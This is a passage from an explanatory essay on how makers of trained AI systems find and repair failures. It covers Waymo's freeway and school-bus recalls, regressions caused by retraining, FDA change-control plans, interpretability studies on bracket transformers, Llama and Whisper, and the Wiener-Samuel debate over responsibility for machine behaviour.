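Waymo said that in the May incidents its software may have put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone, or may have failed to recognise the zone. The company stopped freeway driving again and updated the software on 3,871 cars. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its remote staff's ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Public freeway rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

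The problem continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes how three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

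California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must prove that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

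Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one over how they handle traffic directed by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. In the hand-signal cases, cars had failed to stay stopped when police told them to. One of the two faults still had no fix ten days after the announcement.

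By November Waymo knew that its cars could enter closed lanes, but it couldn't predict which closures the updated software would still get wrong. Its filing doesn't show whether a trained model was at fault. If a car fails to recognise cones, the problem is perception, but if it recognises them and gives another hazard priority, it may be following a hand-written rule.

Waymo said that the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would have added nothing to the injury figures. The lack of collisions is limited reassurance because there were only eleven incidents. Even if each had an independent 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that none did.

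Failures like these cluster because the cars share software. One human driver may misread a line of cones that the next driver reads correctly, but seven Waymo cars running the same program made the same kind of mistake on one day. A successful repair to that program also reaches every car.

### From a noticed failure to a new release

Waymo issued an earlier recall because some cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo also wrote.

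Waymo's fleet monitoring detected an event on 22 September 2025 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Nobody knew yet that it was part of a pattern. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses and found a common cause.

To find the cause of a failure, engineers usually have to reproduce it. They replay the car's recorded sensor data through the same version of the software and check that the same mistake occurs. Then they change one thing at a time to isolate the cause. If the failure doesn't recur in the replay, they can't tell whether a repair has removed it.

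If the fault lies in a trained model, engineers first collect data. A few recordings of the failure are seldom enough, because a large model can memorise them. Engineers search their logs for similar scenes, create variations in simulation, and label both with the behaviour they want. They also need examples that look similar but call for the opposite response, such as a school bus parked with its lights off. They then retrain or fine-tune the model. If the fault lies in a written rule, they change the rule instead.

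Engineers have to retest both the repaired behaviour and everything else the system does. Testing the repair of a rare fault takes many trials. If the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters with a bus, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that the new failure rate is lower. Most of these encounters will be simulated, so the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

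Waymo decided on 30 October to release its repair as a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. After testing, it installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, until all 3,067 affected cars had it. A staged release limits the damage if the repair is faulty. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after it had updated all the cars. Because the company owns the cars and updates them remotely, none had to go back to a garage.

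Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also investigating two of the incidents, which occurred in Austin in January 2026, and has not yet determined a probable cause.

The repair didn't end the problem, but the count doesn't show that it failed altogether. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and nearly a year passed after that. If 40 of every 100 incidents happened in those two months and 60 in the following year, the monthly number would have dropped from 20 to about 5, even though most incidents came after the repair. Waymo's fleet also grew in the meantime, so to judge the repair, NHTSA needs to know how many times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus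 in each period. It also needs to know what caused the later incidents, because a different fault could have had the same result.

### How a repair can disturb behaviour that worked

An update had caused the school-bus fault. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had worked without trouble around stopped school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it, and the older feature, which the update had not changed, moved the car on.

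Within a single trained model, the parts are even harder to separate, because the same weights affect many outputs. For example, a simplified gun detector might give each scene two numbers, one for how closely the hands are held together in front of the body and one for how metallic the object looks. It multiplies each number by a weight of 0.6, adds the results, and raises an alert if the total is above 1. A person holding a shiny crisp bag, with values of 1.0 and 0.8, gets a total of 1.08 and triggers an alert.

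To correct this, engineers take a gradient step on the crisp bag alone to lower its score. In a model this simple, the step subtracts from each weight an amount proportional to the bag's value for that feature. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.50 and 0.52.

| Scene | Hands | Metallic look | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp bag | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.08, alert | 0.92, no alert |
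| Gun half hidden by a hand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08, alert | 0.92, no alert |
| Gun in plain view | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50, alert | 1.28, alert |

The false alarm is gone, but the detector now misses the half-hidden gun, which it used to find. In general, a step of size τ that lowers the score for a scene x changes the score for another scene x′ by

−τ (x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂)

When engineers correct a vision system's score for one scene, its scores for other scenes also change, and the more similar the scene, the larger the change. A gun detector's false alarms are the scenes that look most like guns, so correcting them risks making the detector miss real guns.

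Weights of 0 and 1.2 would classify all three scenes correctly, with scores of 0.96, 1.08 and 1.80. Training would tend towards such weights if the examples included both the half-hidden gun and the crisp bag. Engineers therefore mix old examples with new ones when they retrain, though they still have to anticipate half-hidden guns.

A rise in average accuracy can hide cases that an update broke. Suppose an old version gets 9,400 of 10,000 test cases right and a new one gets 9,500. The new version may have fixed 250 cases and broken 150. A careful engineer lists and checks those 150 cases before release, because a higher average doesn't help a customer who relied on one of those answers.

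### Narrowing where a system may operate

When a repair will take time, the operator can keep the system away from the inputs it handles badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The restriction applied to 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

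The car had detected the water, so better flood recognition would not have been enough. The operating limit worked around the fault without anyone having to correct how the car responded to water it detected. Keeping the cars off freeways in November worked around the problem with closed lanes in the same way.

Limits on where and when a car can drive are quick and easy to check, and they don't change the model's weights. But they protect people only from conditions recognisable in advance. Waymo can look up a storm forecast or the location of a freeway, but it can't map every place where a police officer might direct traffic by hand. Limits also reduce the operator's business, so it is under pressure to lift them early, though in California the company no longer makes that decision alone.

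### Medical changes planned in advance

Waymo could install its school-bus repair first and file the recall afterwards. A US medical device manufacturer often can't do this, because a significant change to an authorised device may need a new FDA application. This requirement protects patients from careless updates but also delays good ones. As a compromise, the rules let the FDA authorise planned modifications along with the original device.

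The manufacturer submits what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each intended modification and the protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, and testing and releasing the modified version. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will deal with the risks.

Say a company sells a retinal-screening device authorised for one type of camera and expects clinics to buy another. Its plan could state how many images from the new camera it will collect, how it will keep the test images out of training, and what accuracy the retrained model must reach on both cameras. The company can use the plan to release the update only if the model meets the standard for each camera, which guards against the kind of damage in the gun-detector example. The device must also keep its intended use, so a plan for a device that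 detects diabetic retinopathy wouldn't cover retraining it to look for glaucoma.

These rules work best for shifts that the manufacturer can foresee. A company that had anticipated dim clinics could have planned to retrain on dim photographs. A company that learned about them only after release would have to check whether its existing plan covered the fix. If it didn't, the company would have to apply again or tell clinics to darken the room.

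### Which failures reach the record

NHTSA opened its first investigation of how Waymo cars behave around school buses in October 2025 because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). People are likely to notice when a car passes a bus with children on board or when a snack leads to a police raid, but they may never notice a sentence that Whisper adds to a transcript.

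Missed detections are especially hard to count. Police in Roseville could check every alert, but if a camera misreads a stolen car's plate, there is no alert to review. The 71% therefore covers only misreadings that produced an alert. Similarly, a gun detector that has never raised a false alarm might still have missed every gun.

Even when an incident is well known, outsiders may have to ask the company how large it was. After power failures in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, reports described Waymo cars stopping in traffic lanes or intersections. California officials then asked the company how many cars had stopped and for how long, according to its reply (Waymo, 2026). Waymo called its freeway incidents largely isolated, while the state called them recurrent. Both descriptions fit the roughly two dozen known cases, and choosing between them would require knowing how many closures the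 cars passed correctly.

Official counts also depend on reporting rules. Waymo (2025) notes that the federal order under which companies report crashes changed in June 2025, so a rise or fall across that date may partly reflect the new rules. Software might one day fill some of the gaps by searching video for incidents that nobody wrote down, but it has the same weaknesses as the systems it would check. *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) describes research in which, in one case out of four, models failed to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

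## Whether looking inside a model predicts what it will do on new inputs

Test results and records of failures cover only inputs that someone has already run through a model. But engineers can also look inside the model and record every number it computes. Interpretability is the study of these internal workings. If it could reveal the rule a model follows from familiar inputs alone, engineers would know what the model does with a photo of a cow on a beach before testing it on one.

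### The tools and what they are for

Much of this work concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models and Whisper. An attention head is a part of a transformer that gives each input position a weight, which sets how much information passes from it to the position being processed. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to test whether they contain certain information, such as whether a recording is noisy. In an ablation, researchers switch off part of a model, for example by setting that part's output to zero, and measure how the model's answers change.

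A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and to security flaws in code.

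Researchers look inside a model to explain a past output, predict a future one or repair a fault. Suppose a classifier labels an empty meadow "cow". An explanation would show that the green ground produced the label. A prediction might be that the classifier will label a cow on a beach "camel". A repair would change the classifier's internals so that the meadow no longer gets the label, but a successful repair is not evidence that researchers can predict what the classifier will do on new inputs.

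### Brackets that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested prediction on a task simple enough for them to know the candidate rules. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones:

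o(j) ≥ c(j) for every position j

Here o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j. The training strings satisfied both rules or neither.

| String | Opening minus closing, after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | valid | valid | yes |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | invalid | invalid | yes |
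|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | valid | invalid | no |

The models had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of heads, their random seeds and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Every model correctly labelled at least 99% of held-out strings of the familiar kinds. But on 1,000 shifted strings like the last one in the table, 66 models called every string valid, as the counting rule requires, and 28 called at least 90% of them invalid, in line with the nesting rule. Most of the others fell in between.

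Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention on familiar strings. The models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the team examined how much weight each attention head gave each bracket from that marker. In the string "()))", the nesting rule is broken from the third position on, because the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. A head with weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4 on the four brackets separates the positions where the rule is broken from those where it holds. The team called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position, in either direction, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

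Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to label most of the shifted strings by the nesting rule. But 32% of the models that did so had no such head, so checking for the head would have missed them.

The team tested the forecast on models not used to fit it. They measured how often it ranked a nesting model above a model of another kind, where random guessing would score 0.5.

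| Basis of the forecast | New runs with familiar settings | Runs with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When engineers had already trained and tested models with the same number of layers and the same penalty, those settings predicted behavior on new inputs better than the attention heads did. Looking inside the model helped when the settings were new, as they usually are when someone designs a new model. Even then, the forecast put about one pair of models in four in the wrong order.

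A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The grammatical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The simpler rule turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question that begins "Doesn't my dog who sing". In 59 of the models, an attention head focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and 76% of those 59 mostly used the grammatical rule on new ones. But about 67% of all 79 models did so, judging by the figures, so the head is a fairly weak sign of which rule a model will use on new sentences.

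### What happened when researchers removed the heads

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, switching them off should make a model follow that rule less. Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly, and the effect depended on the type of head.

Some heads always gave more weight to brackets where the nesting rule was broken. Models with such heads followed the rule less after the change, as expected. Other heads gave more weight to those brackets only if the rule was still broken at the last bracket, and otherwise gave more weight to the rest. Models with this second type followed the rule more closely after the change, so these heads had been making the models follow the rule less, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only this second type.

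The string "())(" suggests why such a head might interfere. The counts of opening and closing brackets are equal again at the last bracket, so the head gives most weight to the first, second and fourth brackets and little to the third, the only one that shows the string is badly nested.

An engineer with only familiar strings could not have predicted these effects. The team had sorted the heads by their behaviour on shifted strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule, partly because a quarter of the heads that changed with the end of the string behaved differently on shifted strings. Removing heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effect there was only weakly related to the effect on shifted strings (a correlation of 0.24). An ablation that seems harmless on familiar data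 is therefore weak evidence of whether the model needs that part on other inputs.

In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing. The heads predicted the models' behaviour but did not cause it.

### A leftover rule that familiar inputs did not reveal

Some of the bracket models followed neither rule on shifted strings. Of the 30 models with one layer and no penalty on large weights, 18 labelled a shifted string valid if it began with an opening bracket and invalid otherwise. They labelled "())(" valid and "))((" invalid, although both have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and are badly nested.

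These models did not use this rule on familiar strings, where they scored at least 99%. The rule would have scored only 75%, because it gives the right label to every valid string but to only half of the invalid ones. Their answers to familiar strings did not show that the first bracket would decide their answers to unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the network learned the rule early in training, when the first bracket was a useful clue. In their account, a better rule later overrode it on familiar strings, but the part of the network that computes the old rule remained and took over when the strings changed. Two observations fit this account. The penalty on large weights, which tends to remove unneeded parts, eliminated the behaviour, and one-layer models that ended up counting had often gone through a stage when they seemed to rely on the first bracket on shifted strings.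 But the team did not locate the leftover part in the weights, so this remains a hypothesis.

Searching for hierarchical heads would not have helped here either. No one-layer model had any, so an engineer choosing between the two known rules would have concluded that all of these models followed the counting rule. That would have been wrong for 18 of them, which followed a third rule the engineer had not considered.

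### Predicting whether a language model's answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer a given prompt correctly. They mainly tested Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks that researchers at least partly understood. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price falls between two limits.

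The method starts from an account of how the model solves the task. For prices, the account is that the model compares the item with each limit and combines the results into a yes or no. To find where the model holds such a result, the researchers swap it between two prompts. Let h₁ and h₂ be the internal numbers for the two prompts, and v a direction of length 1 that may carry the result. They replace h₁ with

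h₁′ = h₁ − (v · h₁) v + (v · h₂) v

This keeps everything from the first prompt except the part along v, which comes from the second. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), h₁ = (2, 1) and h₂ = (1, −2), the amount along v changes from 2 to −1, and h₁′ = (0.2, −1.4). If v carries the result, the model should answer the first prompt using the second prompt's result. A program searches for the set of directions that makes the swap work most reliably.

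Huang and colleagues judge the model's answer to a new prompt with a method they call counterfactual simulation. They copy the new prompt's value along those directions into several older prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new prompt in nine out of ten cases, the score is 0.9. A high score suggests that the model reached its new answer in the usual way, and a low one suggests that something else in the prompt affected it.

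They compared it with the model's confidence and with a probe on the last word of the prompt, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The shifted prompts changed details that should not matter, such as the currency symbol. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a right answer above a wrong one. For the confidence method, it gives the result of the best version.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
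|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, different language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

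Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifted settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. But on familiar price prompts, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. Engineers who chose between them by their scores on familiar data would have picked the ordinary probe, which did little better than guessing once the currency format changed.

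The advantage depends on how well the researchers understand the task. It was large for names and prices, where they had a full account of the steps, and small for multiple-choice questions, which share little beyond their format. The method also needs the new prompt, so engineers can use it to flag a doubtful answer but not to predict before release which prompts will cause trouble. The test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In use, wrong answers would usually be rarer, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

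### Detecting false transcripts inside Whisper

*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) used similar tools to explain some of Whisper's mistakes. The team made 700 synthetic recordings in which an unexpected word sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper transcribed the more likely word in 153 of them. When the team replaced parts of the encoder's activity with activity recorded from white noise, Whisper transcribed the spoken word correctly in 130 of those 153. The preference for likely words therefore seems to arise partly in the encoder, though researchers usually attribute it to the decoder.

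The team also trained probes to tell Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones. The best probe was right for 93.4% of audiobook transcripts and 88.1% of transcripts of volunteers' recordings. Each test covered only about 105 to 120 transcripts, which by Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 12 to 13 percentage points. Transcripts with only one or two wrong words, which the team left out, would probably be harder to sort. The probe uses the decoder's activity at the end of the transcript, so it can identify a bad transcript only after Whisper has written it, although Glazer and colleagues describe this as predicting hallucinations. A company could still use it to hold back bad transcripts.

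Another probe separated speech from other sounds without error, using any one of the decoder's layers from 10 to 28, though the speech and the other sounds came from different collections, which may have made them easier to separate. The team had focused on sounds that Whisper turns into words, so the model's internal numbers distinguished these sounds from speech even though the model transcribed them. Finding information inside a model therefore doesn't show that the output depends on it.

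In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast Whisper's errors from its encoder, which finishes before the decoder writes any of the transcript. Their probes predicted which sounds without speech would pass Whisper's own filters as speech. Like the models they examine, the probes needed varied training data to work well on new inputs. For large-v3, probes trained on one small collection of noises ranked held-back clips from that collection correctly in 68% of pairs, averaged over the encoder's layers. On three other collections they were right in only 56% or 57% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. After training on almost 62,000 clips from several collections, the probes reached 80% on a collection of city sounds that was not among them.

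### Repairing Whisper from the inside

Several teams have used Whisper's internals to reduce the text it writes when nobody speaks. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible in large-v3, whose decoder has 20 heads in each layer. They switched off the head at one numbered position at a time, apparently across all the layers, and ran the model on 8,732 clips of city sounds. The unchanged model wrote something for 99.97% of the clips. Switching off positions 1, 6 and 11 together lowered this to 24.10% but raised the word error rate on clear audiobooks from 2.12% to 3.57%.

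Switching off more heads did not always help. When position 0 was switched off along with the three, the rate of false text went back up to 28.91% and the word error rate jumped to 15.87%. The heads' effects don't simply add up, so testing them one at a time can't show what a combination will do.

The team then retrained only those three positions in every decoder layer, using 105 hours of sounds without speech and empty transcripts as labels.

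| Version of large-v3 | Clips with false text | Word error rate, clear audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Three positions switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |
| Three positions retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% |

Retraining the whole decoder on the same sounds made the model useless for speech, so this repair depended heavily on knowing where to make the change. But Wang and colleagues chose the heads and tested the repair on the same clips, so it may work somewhat less well on other sounds. They also checked speech only on English audiobooks. Zolkepli had found that training on audio without speech can make a model miss short spoken phrases, and long audiobook sentences are unlikely to reveal this problem.

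Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder's activations while the model ran, without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder to express the activations as features and picked the ten that best distinguished clips with false text from other clips. They then shifted each feature by several times its average size, away from the values associated with false text. In the strongest setting, they did this at two layers.

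| Setting for large-v3 | False text on audio without speech | Word error rate, clear audiobooks | Word error rate, harder audiobooks | Character error rate, Chinese read speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 10.54% |
| Shift at layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 39.27% |
| Shift at layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 66.24% |

The second shift reduced false text by less than two percentage points and considerably raised every error rate on speech. Part of the damage to Chinese probably comes from the autoencoder. Converting the activity to features and back, without any shift, already doubled the Chinese error rate on average. The likely explanation given in the paper is that the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech.

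Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder instead. They compared its activity on sounds that led to false text with its activity on sounds that Whisper correctly left blank, and found the main directions in which the two differed. While the model ran, they subtracted the activity along those directions, the same calculation that other researchers use to remove a concept during fine-tuning. Averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections, false text fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. The directions came from 1,200 clips in one collection and worked on two others, so the repair carried over to unfamiliar sounds. However, it also made Whisper reject some real speech as silence. With large-v3, this happened to 9.69% of the audiobook recordings used for tuning. Making the change only for audio that Whisper already rated as possibly silent lowered that figure to 1.85% but left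 more false text.

The three studies' final rates can't be ranked against each other, because they count failures differently.

All three repairs started from a failure that users had complained about for years, as did the work of Glazer and colleagues on recordings that make Whisper repeat itself endlessly. They found that altering just one of 640 comparable heads in the decoder reduced the repetition by 78.1%. The diagnosis is precise, but they needed 102 recordings prone to repetition before they could make it.

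### Image classifiers and saliency maps

Researchers can also look for signs that an image is unfamiliar to a classifier. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, neither of which has a category in ImageNet. The classifiers' internal activity varied much more between rangoli than between pictures of a familiar category, and they gave the rangoli many unrelated labels. Unusually varied activity could therefore serve as a warning, but it doesn't predict which label a rangoli will get, and the researchers needed a set of rangoli pictures to measure it.

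For explaining a single label, a common tool is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would most alter the model's score. A map that highlights the grass under a cow would give an engineer good reason to suspect a shortcut. A map can also miss one. Suppose a classifier computes

score = min(1, s + g)

where s measures how cow-like the animal's shape is and g how green the ground is, each from 0 to 1. It answers "cow" when the score is above 0.5. For a cow on grass, with s = g = 0.9, the sum is 1.8 and the score is capped at 1. A small change to either leaves the score at 1, so the map highlights neither the animal nor the ground. But the classifier also answers "cow" for a camel on grass, where s = 0, g = 0.9 and the score is 0.9. There the map does highlight the ground. The shortcut becomes visible only once somebody has a picture on which it causes a mistake.

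A heatmap can accurately show that a classifier relied on the grass in a photo of a cow without showing whether the cow's shape would outweigh the background on a beach. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount a criticism from Leavitt and Morcos that heatmaps and similar pictures help researchers form intuitions but often come with no claim that a test could refute. An engineer can get around this by using the heatmap to make a prediction, for instance that pasting the cow onto sand will change the label, and then testing it. The criticism is about what heatmaps can establish, not how often they miss shortcuts in practice.

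Some image models have an interpretable step built in. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts chosen by experts, such as particular signs of joint damage in a knee X-ray, and bases its answer only on those. A doctor who sees that the model got a concept wrong can correct it and get a new answer. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which such corrections significantly improved results for knee osteoarthritis. They add that the concepts seldom transfer to other tasks or even other datasets, so experts have to choose them again each time.

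### Why explanations fail on new inputs

When researchers check an explanation of a model only on familiar data, more than one explanation can fit, just as more than one rule can fit the model's training data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a part of the network that is active whenever the model picks a masculine word. This part might respond to doctors or to men. Every training sentence fits both descriptions, but only the first would make the model biased. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a sentence about a female doctor or about a man who isn't a doctor.

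Lee and colleagues describe such a failure in a real model. Researchers had used chat-formatted text to identify a feature linked to refusing harmful requests, but the feature no longer worked as expected when the model received ordinary web text. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features if their random starting values differ, so a researcher who inspects the features from only one may miss something the other would have shown.

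Even a very long list of features leaves out some of what happens inside a model. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, so up to 35% lay outside the features the researchers could inspect. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to test whether the features faithfully capture the model's computation. A leftover rule that is inactive on familiar inputs would be especially easy to miss, because researchers choose and name features by looking at the inputs that activate them.

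The clearest forecasts also come from very small models. The bracket transformers had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and the question-forming models had about 19 million. Llama-3-8B has eight billion, but Huang and colleagues predicted only whether its answers were right. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to larger models, where a single attention head matters less. They also had hundreds of models to compare, which nobody has for a large commercial system.

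In nearly all of this work, researchers knew what they were looking for. Li and colleagues defined hierarchical heads by the nesting rule, and the Whisper teams started from recordings that produced false text. An engineer who already suspects that a model counts brackets can test it on "())(", which is more reliable than inspecting its attention heads. Inspection would be most valuable for failures that nobody has thought to test, but the evidence that it predicts behavior is weakest for those failures.

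### The case for expecting more

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could find such failures by suggesting new tests. In their example, before anyone has thought of gender bias in translation, researchers notice that a model's internal directions for profession and gender overlap. This leads them to write sentences about female doctors, on which the model may fail. The inspection doesn't have to be conclusive, because the new sentences will show whether the suspicion was right. The approach is still a proposal, and Lee and colleagues say that its claims about a model's internals should be open to refutation, hold up when repeated, and predict something new. They rate four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and find that none meets all three standards.

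Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, see promise in studying models while they train. They point out that most research on internal mechanisms describes a single finished model, so it can't show whether the next one will work the same way. Developers can already predict a language model's average loss before training it, from its size and the amount of computation. Biderman and colleagues want to extend this to particular behaviours, then to intervene when training is going badly, and eventually to design training that reliably gives the desired result. Researchers have made some progress on the first step. Versions of a model saved partway through training are better predictors of which texts it will end up memorising than smaller, fully trained models are. Another study found that the main mechanisms in language models stay broadly the same across training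 and model sizes.

The bracket models offer some support for working on training. Inspecting the finished models did not reveal where the leftover rule was, but the penalty on large weights kept it out of all 60 one-layer models trained with it. However, all 60 followed the counting rule, which would not help an engineer who wanted nesting. The same penalty favoured nesting in two-layer models and counting again in three-layer models.

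## Whether makers answer for behaviour they could not foresee

Testing and inspection do not let makers foresee everything a trained model will do. The dispute over whether this excuses them when the model causes harm goes back to 1960 and a program that played checkers.

### Wiener and Samuel on a checkers program

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the common assurance that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, so people can always step in and change what it does. His main example was IBM's checkers program. It scored positions by weighted factors, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces could move, and learned by adjusting the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape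 from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

The programmer was Arthur Samuel, who replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main passage, which begins "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, people get out only what they have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The fuller quotation in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

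Both men could be right, because they meant different parts of control. Suppose the program scores a position as 1.0 × (lead in pieces) + 0.1 × (lead in available moves). One line of play wins a piece but leaves the program two moves behind, for a score of 0.8. Another wins nothing but leaves it two moves ahead, for a score of 0.2, so the program chooses the first. If practice then raises the second weight to 0.4, the scores become 0.2 and 0.8, and the program chooses the second. Samuel chose the factors and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but he didn't choose 0.4 and probably couldn't have predicted the new move.

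Samuel was talking about how people shape a program, while Wiener was concerned with whether they could foresee and correct its behaviour. Wiener conceded much of Samuel's point, since he described the program's stock of factors as rigid. He also accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but they might do so too late to correct it, as a driver may see a wall too late to brake.

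Wiener also argued that the power to intervene is useless without timely information. He compared people who can intervene but lack that information to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand because they can't sense where their limbs are. The owner of an automatic bottle factory can switch it off at any time, but may go bankrupt if they learn six months late that nobody is buying the bottles. In Baltimore County, staff cancelled the false gun alert, but the police who could have turned back didn't see the cancellation.

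Samuel later made a stronger claim. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his view that people must understand intelligence better than the machine does before they can instruct it, and that their control will grow with their understanding. The first part has not held up, because engineers trained ResNet without knowing what rule it would follow. The second part is close to Wiener's position, because it makes control depend on understanding.

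In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He meant that if a machine's intentions come from people, people are also to blame for its faults. This assumes that people who shaped a machine can answer for behaviour they couldn't foresee.

### Matthias's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, rejected that assumption. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

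1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it.
2. They control it only if they can predict what it will do.
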